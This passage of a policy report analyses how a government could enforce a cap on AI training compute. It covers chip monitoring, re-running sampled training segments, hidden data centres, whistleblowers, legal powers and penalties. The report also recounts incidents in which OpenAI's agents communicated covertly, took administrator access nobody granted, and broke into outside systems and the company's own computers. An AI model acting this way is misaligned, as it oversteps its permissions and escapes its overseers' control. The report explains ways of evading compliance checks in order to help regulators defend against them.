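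The last part would be the most useful for a cap because it would count operations directly. H100s already have counters for this, but their makers designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. According to Kimpson and colleagues, as of November 2026 chips still lacked monitoring software that an outsider could confirm was unaltered.

Petrie and Aarne think that signed software records are probably not secure against a sophisticated operator with unlimited physical access to the chips. But they add that the records may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break the system. This seems right for most companies. A few experts could break the protection on one chip, but to hide a run near the cap, a company would need to falsify records from thousands of chips, and anyone involved could report it.

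Signed records can prove that a chip ran particular software, but an operator can run other software that doesn't produce records. The law would therefore have to treat chip-hours without a valid signature as unexplained in the compute account. It would also need a transition period, because many chips now in use can't produce the required records.

### Repeating part of a training run

Training proceeds in small steps, and the result of each step depends on the model's current parameters, the next batch of data and the code. Someone who has all of these can repeat part of a run and check the result. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for the authority to do this without taking the developer's records on trust:

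1. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, and keeps a record of the data and settings.
2. It sends the authority a hash of each record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The developer can therefore keep the record secret for now but can't rewrite it later.
3. The authority selects some segments between checkpoints at random.
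4. A secure cluster repeats those segments, and the authority compares the results with the developer's next checkpoints.

Suppose a share *f* of the segments is false and the authority checks *k* of them. The chance that one random segment is honest is 1 − f, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

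If 5% of the segments are false, checking 60 gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 60.

The authority can apply the same formula to a whole compute account by dividing the logged work into pieces with equal chip-hours. A secret 90-day run at the cap would use 32% of the chip-hours on 100,000 chips, but 3.2% on a million.

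| False share | Chance of detection with 60 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | Over 99.9% | 8 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 3.2% | 86% | 93 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Sampling thus catches large lies reliably but often misses small ones. This suits a cap fairly well, since at all but the biggest companies, hiding a forbidden run would mean falsifying a large share of the report. The formula assumes that the authority recognises every false segment it repeats. If it recognised only 80% of them, the chance of catching a 5% false share with 60 checks would fall to 91%.

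Recognising a false segment is difficult because repeating an honest one may not give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit format. Adding the first two numbers and then the third gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Different chips can produce such differences when running the same calculation, and these can build up during training.

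The usual solution is to accept small differences between the repeated result and the developer's checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) measures this difference relative to how much the model changed during that segment. A stricter tolerance accepts fewer false segments but rejects more honest ones. The authority also has to start from the developer's own checkpoint because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs with different random starting points end with different but equally valid models.

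Badash and colleagues' program could avoid much of this problem. It reproduces the matrix multiplications of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and in their tests every result matched exactly. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in training. Ordinary processors are far slower than AI chips, though, so the authority would probably do most of its checking on AI chips and use this program to settle disputed results.

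The cost of repeating parts of a training run depends on how many checkpoints the developer saves. The run in the earlier example used 9 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints, repeating 60 segments would take 6% of the original compute, or 3.75 million chip-hours. That would cost $7.5 million at $2 per chip-hour and occupy 5,000 chips for a month. With 10,000 checkpoints, repeating 60 segments would cost $750,000 and take about three days on the same chips.

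Each checkpoint may take up terabytes of storage. At five terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints would fill 50 petabytes. If the authority chose its samples every few days, the developer could delete the other checkpoints and would need less storage. Checking during the run would also help the authority act before the run crossed the cap.

The secure cluster is a bigger obstacle for treaties than for national law. Scher and Thiergart say it would be difficult to create shared computing infrastructure that rival states both trust. Within one country, the authority could own the cluster, keep it on the developer's premises and disconnect it from outside networks. The developer would still have to trust the authority's staff with parts of its model, code and data.

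Re-running declared work can show that it is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues would therefore also measure power, to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips appear to have done. The 5.9% figure above comes from a combination of this kind.

### What false alarms would cost

Suppose the authority monitors 1,000 registered sites whose owners declare no large training runs. It tests each site once a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If every site obeys the law, the expected number of false alarms in a year is:

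1,000 sites × 365 days × 0.001 = 365

This assumes a new test each day. The test that Kimpson and colleagues used can also run continuously, keeping the false-alarm rate at about 0.1% for the whole period. That would mean about one false alarm across all 1,000 sites, but a test that has gone months without an alarm may take longer to detect a new training run. In their simulation, the test gave 3 false alarms in 2,000 day-long recordings without a large training run. At that slightly higher rate of 0.15%, daily tests would produce about 550 false alarms a year.

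Testing every five-minute recording on its own would raise too many false alarms to act on. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording, 1,000 sites would produce 2,880 false alarms a day, or about a million a year.

One false alarm a day is manageable if the response is modest. If a specialist needed one working day to compare each alarm with the site's compute account and job logs, two full-time staff could handle them all. Shutting down a site after every alarm would do far more damage. Over a year, about 300 of the 1,000 lawful sites would have at least one false alarm, while probably very few sites would have a forbidden run, so an alarm alone is weak evidence of guilt. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

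The authority could also wait to see whether the alarm repeats. If false alarms were independent, it would expect two on consecutive days at the same site only about once every three years nationwide. A hidden run would often set off the alarm again, and waiting an extra day would let a run on 100,000 of the example chips use only another 3.5% of the cap.

False alarms at a real site may not be independent, because the same cause could set off the alarm every day. Some lawful work, such as processing a large batch of requests, can have the same steady rhythm as training, and so can the power controls in some chips. If a site has repeated alarms, the authority should ask the owner to identify the work responsible and then re-run a sample of it.

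## Violations that reports and checks could miss

The authority could miss five kinds of violation even if it combined reports, audits and meters. For each kind, the table gives the evidence most likely to reveal it and one source that can't reveal it.

| Violation | Most likely to reveal it | Cannot reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training at an undeclared data centre | Chip sales records | The company's compute account, which lists only declared chips |
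| Training spread over clusters below the registration line | A registry of individual chips, and insiders | The cluster register |
| Training logged as research or customer service | Re-running a sample of the logged jobs | The unexplained hours in the compute account |
| Undercounting near the cap | Chip-hours from a cloud provider or auditor | A power meter that detects training |
| A run that a domestic company moves abroad | The company's financial records and staff | Meters and inspections at home |

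### Undeclared data centres

Audits and meters work only at sites the authority knows about. It can look for others by comparing its register with chip sales, grid connections and satellite images.

Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. The authority would subtract exported, scrapped and registered chips from the total sold and count the rest as missing. Epoch AI couldn't trace about 4.5 million chips worldwide to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million untraced. That number is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since the missing chips probably have many owners in many countries.

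A national authority could trace more chips by ordering sellers and buyers to report, but it would need very accurate records. Suppose a country has ten million AI chips. If 1% of them are missing from the records, those 100,000 chips would be enough to reach the cap in 29 days. About 8,000 of these chips could reach it in a year, so to rule out a hidden cluster of that size, the authority would have to trace all but 0.08% of the country's chips.

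Large sites also need large grid connections. Scher and colleagues compare the power use of a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city, and its transmission lines are visible from space. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts continuously. The local utility would notice, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can look much the same in its records. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. A connection of this size therefore gives the authority a reason to visit but doesn't show what is inside. A site with only 100 chips draws about as much power as an ordinary commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

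Satellite images help find data centres because chips produce heat and large cooling systems are easy to recognise. Epoch AI has catalogued 96 AI data centres, ranging from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. It also uses building permits and thermal images from drones, but warns in its methodology that the chips' owner and user may remain unclear. 404 Media notes that some construction records aren't public because state and local laws vary. A national authority could require local governments to send it every permit for a large data centre.

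Satellite images are much less useful for finding data centres below about 10 megawatts. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A fairly small building with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers that look out of place. One with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they expect the larger ones to be difficult to conceal.

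For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips and their supply chain. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence. Images will also become less useful as chips improve, because a 10-megawatt site will be able to do more training each year without looking any different.

### Training spread over small clusters

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that developers using clusters below proposed registration thresholds could exceed 10²⁴ operations with about $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with about $31 million, and 10²⁶ with about $3.8 billion. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty.

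The estimates come from a simulator, and the lowest is the best supported. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is about half of 10²⁴ but only about 1/200 of 10²⁶. Model quality also falls at larger scales. In the simulation, a model trained this way with 10²⁶ operations was only about as good as one trained normally with 2.1 × 10²⁵. At the same price per chip, the hardware for 10²⁶ operations would also cost about nine times as much as a single cluster of 8,000 H100s, which could reach that total in a year. A company with $3.8 billion to spend would therefore have little reason to break a cap of 10²⁶ this way, but thousands of companies could afford $1.6 million.

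**Chip tracking.** A registry of individual chips doesn't depend on how their owner groups them. It is especially useful against spread-out training, which is inefficient and needs more chips, so more would be missing from the registry. Future chips could also confirm their location. A server at a known place would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay would set an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. If many chips stopped replying, the authority would know to investigate. Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and other non-state groups. But many existing chips can't support the checks, so this gap would last until those chips wear out.

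Most proposed registration thresholds are based only on a cluster's speed, but its memory also limits the size of the model it can train efficiently. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI therefore added a memory limit to the draft treaty's definition. An owner would have to register any cluster with more speed or more high-bandwidth memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes. MIRI said in its April summary this would nearly double a violator's costs. In a later paper, Rahman puts the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ operations and says the violator would need about five times as many clusters to reach the same model quality. Ordinary research workstations and single AI servers would stay below the limit. For a registration threshold of 8,000 chips, the equivalent memory limit would be 640,000 gigabytes.

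Even if inspectors found one small cluster, they might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger training run. A law could require owners of clusters well below the registration threshold to keep job logs for a few years, without requiring them to file the logs. An owner with no logs would then be breaking the law even if inspectors could not find the other clusters.

**Forensic accounting.** Companies have to pay for chips, buildings, electricity and technicians. Accountants could compare these payments, across all of a company's subsidiaries, with the registry and the sellers' records. Rahman thinks purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars are easy to detect when private companies make them in a market economy. But a purchase of $1.6 million could pass as routine office equipment at a large technology company.

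**Insider reports.** A run spread over hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them might report it. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against non-state groups and not very effective against governments, which is encouraging for a domestic cap. Such programmes would probably work less well against the cheapest violations, which might involve only a few people.

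Rahman advises against monitoring internet traffic, because it would rarely detect this kind of training, and against limiting connection speeds, because that would impose an extreme burden on everyone else.

### Training logged as research or customer service

A cap applies whatever a training run is for, so calling the run "research" shouldn't make it legal. But the label matters if it makes auditors less likely to examine the job. Many real experiments involve training, so detecting training doesn't show that anything is wrong. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to classify what chips are doing from outside measurements, but more feasible if inspectors have temporary access to the code.

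The authority should therefore add up compute by model instead of by job. It could use the log's links between jobs to count all training of the same model towards one total, and inspectors could re-run a sample of the jobs to check that the links were true. Any model whose total was about to pass 10²⁵ operations would need approval, even if every job counted in that total was an experiment.

Customer service is easier to check because it leaves records with customers. The compute account in the earlier example listed 90 million chip-hours for it. Suppose the company's model has 500 billion parameters, so producing one token takes about 10¹² operations, and the chips achieve 10% of their peak speed while serving customers. Then:

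- One chip-hour produces about 360,000 tokens.
- The 90 million chip-hours should have produced about 32 trillion tokens.
- If bills and usage logs show only 20 trillion, they explain 56 million chip-hours and leave 34 million, enough for about half of a run at the cap.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of 10%. At 6%, the same 20 trillion tokens would account for all the hours. Inspectors should measure the rate themselves by running a sample of requests on the same type of chip.

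### Totals just below the cap

A developer can also declare a run but leave out part of its compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine sources of compute that legal thresholds may fail to count: fine-tuning, reusing earlier models, expanding an existing model and running the finished model. A detailed counting rule would cover much of this compute if developers also had to list every earlier model that contributed to the new one.

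The authority should concentrate on runs close to the limit. Two reasonable counts of the same run often differ by a factor of 1.4, so the authority could do its own hardware count for every run declared above about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Some doubt would remain because utilisation is uncertain.

This is probably the least worrying of the five gaps. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a developer that exceeds the cap by 5% gains only as much as it would from about 16 days of algorithmic progress. A regulator that wanted a margin of safety could approve only runs up to 90% of the cap.

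### Runs moved abroad

A national law can forbid a domestic company from exceeding the cap anywhere in the world, but much of the evidence is harder to collect abroad. Without the host country's help, the authority can't install meters there or order a utility to hand over its records. Satellite images are still available, and Epoch AI's catalogue includes two sites in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, but an image of a data centre doesn't show whether an American company is training a model there.

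The government can still investigate the company itself. Its accounts should show payments to foreign subsidiaries and cloud providers, export records should show where American chips went, and some of the engineers who know about the run probably still work in the home country. Rahman warns that one country's whistleblower programme has trouble reaching insiders at another government's projects, but this matters less when the insiders work for a domestic company.

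Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly in their disclosures that they use no compute outside the account. For a cap, that statement should cover subsidiaries and partners worldwide. The law could also bar domestic companies from renting large amounts of compute from foreign providers that don't agree to report usage to the authority. Before using or selling a model at home, a developer could also have to state where it trained the model and with how much compute. A company could still avoid this last check by keeping an illegal model secret and using it only abroad.

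### Lies, errors and ignorance

A false report may be a lie or a mistake, and mistakes sometimes happen because the managers who sign the report don't know what is happening on their own computers. The authority needs to tell lies from mistakes because a heavy fine may deter a liar but won't help a company that lacks the information to report accurately.

Patterns across several reports can help distinguish deliberate underreporting from honest mistakes. Under a fixed counting method, honest mistakes should make some totals too high and others too low. If both were equally likely, the chance that ten mistakes in a row would all be too low is about one in a thousand. Dated internal records are better evidence, since they can show who knew the correct figure before the company filed the wrong one.

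OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that a company's leaders may know little about what its AI agents are doing. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes warnings that began weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that the rules didn't allow. An alert on June 27 led staff to related activity, but they decided not to stop the test. From June 26 to July 4, agents ran commands on an internal server using administrator access that nobody had given them. Staff took the server offline on July 5, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that the agents had been communicating with one another.

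Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19, agents took control of more of OpenAI's research computers. This set off an alert that led the company to connect its agents to the attack a day later. If an officer had signed a statement on July 17 that OpenAI's computers had done only authorised work, the statement would have been false, even though the officer might well have believed it.

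Agents with administrator access might be able to start jobs or change logs, which is a serious problem for compute accounts. However, the agents in this incident broke into computers, which isn't evidence that OpenAI hid a training run or misstated its compute. Managers would also find a run at the cap much harder to overlook, because it would use chip time worth about $139 million and someone would have to take those chips away from other projects.

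Outside reviewers saw only part of what happened. According to METR (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on July 7 to 13. The takeover of OpenAI's own computers on July 19 came after that period.

A breach of an Australian government website makes it possible to separate ignorance from delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates:

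| Period | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | An agent broke into a Medicare data portal, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by the end of this period | 54 |
| August 12 to September 10 | OpenAI knew but had not told the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| September 10 to 19 | The agency had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 9 |

OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days, since it found it by reviewing billions of past agent runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company took too long, according to ABC News. In 29 days, 100,000 example chips could complete a training run at the cap. The government was at fault for the last nine days. OpenAI had emailed an address for public tip-offs, and staff there didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. An authority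 enforcing a cap would need a reporting channel that someone monitors at all times.

In another case, OpenAI employees had known for weeks that agents had taken over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents it disclosed in October as critical but hadn't discovered or disclosed them for months.

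These cases are a poor basis for comparing OpenAI with its rivals. OpenAI searched its records and published much of what it found, partly under a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released in September with six reports. A company that searched less would have fewer incidents to disclose. The cases also don't show how quickly OpenAI would report under a clear legal duty. Such a duty should set a deadline of a few days, starting when anyone at the company documents the problem, so that slow internal communication doesn't extend it.

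### How the level of the cap changes the gap

Lowering the cap makes every violation harder to detect, but hidden hardware becomes a problem fastest. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about one kilowatt per chip and the earlier assumption of a one-year run on the example chips.

| Cap | Chips for a one-year run | Power | Satellite detection | Rahman's cost for spread-out training |
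|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 8 MW | Uncertain | $3.8 billion |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 0.8 MW | Unreliable | $31 million |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.08 MW | Almost impossible | $1.6 million |

Lowering the cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would cut the estimated cost of spread-out training more than 100-fold. An undeclared data centre could also be a tenth of the size, with cooling equipment like a supermarket's. Sales records are unlikely to be accurate enough to rule out a hidden one-year run. If the country had ten million chips, the authority would have to trace all but 800 of them, or all but 80 with a cap of 10²⁴.

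Declared sites would remain more manageable, since the authority would at least know where the chips were and could add meters or inspectors.

A cap lowered to keep up with better algorithms could reach 10²⁵ in about two years. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if the authority tracks every new chip, it only has to search for chips sold before tracking began. A government that expects to lower its cap should therefore start registering individual chips while the cap is still high, even if it doesn't yet need such detailed records.

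## Inspection, whistleblowers and penalties

A company may have bought more chips than it registered, or an engineer may report an unapproved run to the authority, but neither proves a violation. The authority still has to obtain records, enter the data centre, stop the run and punish the company, and each step needs its own legal power. American agencies have versions of most of these powers for other purposes, but none appears able to use them against a training run simply because it is too large.

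| Step | Power needed | Position in the United States, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy or tip | A duty to report compute, and protection for employees who speak up | No federal compute reports. California protects some AI employees |
| Demand for records | Subpoena | Available for industry studies under the Defense Production Act, which Congress must renew periodically, and for consumer-protection cases |
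| Inspection | Right of entry, usually with a warrant | The same Act covers premises, but no agency appears to inspect AI data centres routinely |
| Order to stop | Power to suspend a run, or a court injunction | No power to stop training because of its size |
| Penalty | A legal cap, with penalties for exceeding it | No cap, though lying to a federal agency is already a crime |

### Tips from employees

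A run near the cap needs many people, from the technicians who install and repair the chips to the engineers who write the training code. If each of *n* people who know about the run has an independent chance *p* of reporting it, the formula used earlier for sampling gives:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows about a run has a 2% chance of reporting it, the authority has a 10% chance of hearing about a run that five people know of, a 64% chance with 50 people and a 98% chance with 200. These figures assume that people decide independently, which real employees don't, and a company planning a violation would choose people it trusted. Most of the others would know only their own part of the job. For example, a technician who replaces failed chips has no reason to know how many operations a run has used.

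The authority could give each approved run a number that anyone working on it can check, so that a technician could notice a missing approval without knowing anything about the model. Tips will become less likely if AI agents take over more of the engineering, because fewer people will need to know about a run.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

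These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes most training engineers and data-centre technicians. An older provision, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to the government. It would cover reports about a federal cap, but might not protect a technician working in Texas.

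The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law involving AI. Someone who lost a job for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and a confidentiality agreement couldn't remove these rights. The bill doesn't appear to have become law. If Congress enacted both this bill and a cap, the technician in Texas would have protection.

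Protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone who would be giving up a well-paid career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. At those rates, a $2 billion penalty would bring an informant at least $200 million. Large rewards also attract weak tips, but an authority with a register of chips and approved runs could check many of them in a day. The authority should also offer leniency to people who worked on the run, since they have the best evidence and the most to fear from coming forward.

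### Demands for records

After a tip, the authority would demand job logs, invoices and chip inventories. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand company records without first having evidence of a violation, if the demand is within the agency's legal authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry.

A company that truthfully reports a run above the cap admits a violation, which raises the question of self-incrimination. The Fifth Amendment privilege belongs to individuals, so a company can't refuse to produce records on the ground that they would incriminate it. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who keeps those records must hand them over even if they also incriminate the employee. But the government can't force an officer to give self-incriminating testimony, and a signed attestation might count as testimony.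 The law should therefore require the company to appoint another signatory if an officer invokes the privilege.

Companies could also object that compulsory reports violate their freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and similar content. The court thought the requirement forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects.

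Supporters of compute reports could cite *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed a state to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertisements. Developers would reply that a report of training compute isn't an advertisement. A closer precedent is *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), in which a federal appeals court upheld a rule requiring investment managers to report their holdings to the SEC, which could keep the reports confidential. Chip-hours are also facts that a regulator can keep confidential, so supporters seem to have the better case. A requirement that developers explain their views on catastrophic risk would be easier to challenge.

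Delay may be a bigger problem than constitutional limits. A company can contest a subpoena in court before complying, and a large training run could cross the cap in the meantime. The statute could give companies a few days to comply and suspend a run's approval if the company missed the deadline.

A pending Senate bill, S. 2938, comes fairly close to giving the government the access to records that a cap needs. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, and would require their developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

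### Entering a data centre

The Fourth Amendment usually requires a warrant to inspect business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected warrantless workplace safety inspections but made the warrants fairly easy to obtain. Inspectors don't need evidence of a violation if they chose the business under a neutral general plan, such as visiting a random tenth of registered sites each year. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the visit can still be a surprise.

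*New York v. Burger* (1987) allows inspections of closely regulated businesses without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections need to be warrantless to work, and the statute limits their time, place and scope. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels to the only four industries it had recognised as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

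An authority could argue that large AI clusters belong on the list of closely regulated industries. Its reasons would be that Congress had found some training dangerous to the public before imposing a cap, that owners would know from their registration that inspectors might come, and that digital evidence can disappear quickly. Owners would answer that computing has no tradition of close regulation and that a data centre holds many customers' private information. *Patel* somewhat strengthens the owners' case. The authority would gain little by arguing this in court, because a judge can grant a warrant within a day.

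Permanent equipment, such as a sealed power meter, is harder to justify under a warrant that covers a single visit, but the law could make it a condition of operating a registered cluster. Companies might challenge this condition as forcing them to give up their Fourth Amendment rights, so the statute should specify what the equipment records and who may see the data.

Inspectors would also see trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that the government may owe compensation if it publishes trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. This is another reason to restrict what the authority may do with the records.

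### Ordering a run to stop

The federal government has already interrupted the use of finished models. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). OpenAI made significant changes to another model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. The controls restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's best models, so they are a poor precedent for stopping an American company from training a model in the United States for its own use.

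S. 2938 has a similar limit. The bill would forbid developers who don't comply from deploying a model, but Congress.wiki's copy of the text defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could finish a forbidden run and keep using the model internally.

Enforcing a cap requires stop orders that take effect before a full hearing. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a good precedent because the Supreme Court upheld a law letting inspectors immediately close mines that posed an imminent danger, with a prompt hearing afterwards. Developers would point out that training without approval is less obviously dangerous than an unsafe mine. Congress could strengthen the authority's position by stating in the statute why exceeding the cap is dangerous and guaranteeing a hearing within five days.

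A five-day pause is short enough to limit the cost of a mistaken order. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $24 million over the five days, and the developer can resume from its last saved checkpoint. If the run was illegal, five more days of training would have used another 17% of the cap. The government could compensate companies for groundless pauses, which would also discourage careless orders.

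### How large the penalty must be

A company that cares only about money will obey the cap if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose a forbidden run would bring the company $1 billion and the authority has a 50% chance of detecting it. To deter the run, the penalty must exceed $2 billion. That assumes every detected run is successfully prosecuted. If the authority won only 80% of its cases, the chance of a penalty would fall to 40% and the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion.

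The fine needed to deter a violation is smaller if the authority also takes away the gain. If the authority catches a company and destroys the model before it earns a profit, the company loses the $1 billion gain and also pays the fine.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the company keeps the gain | Fine needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
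| 10% | $10 billion | $9 billion |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models built from improperly obtained data, so ordering a model destroyed has some precedent. But the developers would keep what they learned from the training run, and the company may already have earned money from the model.

The table below compares three laws and proposals using the same 50% chance of detection.

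| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $0.5 million |
| EU AI Act, for a developer with $10 billion in turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million | $150 million |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Dissolution of the company, and up to 20 years in prison | Half the company's value, before counting prison |

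The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would exceed $2 billion only for a company with turnover above about $67 billion. The EU has no cap on training compute, so these fines punish breaches of the AI Act's duties, including giving the European Commission false information. A percentage of turnover, like SB 53's revenue test, is also lenient on startups with little revenue. A law capping compute could instead set the fine at a multiple of the training run's cost or of the company's expected gain, whichever was larger.

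Dissolution would deter most established companies, but a 50% chance of being caught and dissolved wouldn't deter a startup worth $1 billion from cheating to gain another $1 billion. Prison matters more there because executives can't pass the sentence on to investors. Knowingly lying to a federal agency already carries up to five years in prison, so an officer who knowingly signed a false compute report could be imprisoned even without a new criminal law.

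Very severe penalties can be hard to impose. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction over the Enron scandal, thousands of innocent employees lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. A government might hesitate to dissolve an AI company that millions of people and other businesses depend on. Also, if dissolution were the only penalty, a company that had already crossed the cap would have no reason to stop. Fines that rise with the excess compute would give it one, and dissolution could be reserved for repeated or deliberate violations.

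In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants facing civil fines for securities fraud have a right to a jury trial. The authority should therefore expect to seek fines for false reports in court rather than before its own judges. The Constitution also forbids fines grossly out of proportion to the offence, and a fine based on the violator's gain would be easier to defend than an arbitrary sum.

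### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

S. 5493, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of "advanced" AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. While it lasted, the pause would work much like a compute cap at that level.

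The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so other agencies would have to enforce much of it while the department was still hiring. After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The plans could serve as the advance applications that a cap needs.

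The permanent ban depends on a system's abilities instead of its compute. It covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary from Sanders and Casar also included systems that match human performance. In it, they call dissolution the "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

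The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, and critics have focused on this part. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first trait as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason points out that the sponsors said current models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their description the bill would outlaw models already in use. It also objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

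The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

Sanders replies that companies whose leaders admit they are losing control shouldn't be free to make their products more advanced. Casar says that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's tolerance for risk. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

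The sponsors' argument justifies binding rules, but it doesn't address the complaint that the precursor traits are too broad. A criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and reasonable engineers could disagree about when a model "greatly" accelerates research. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations gives much clearer notice, provided the law also specifies how to count them. Under a compute cap, prison for recklessness would be easier to defend if it applied only to officers who signed reports without making basic checks.

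Fortune reported in September that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. Such a bill could leave out the 10²⁵ threshold, the part of the current proposal that an authority could check by counting chip-hours.

### The Super Intelligence Force

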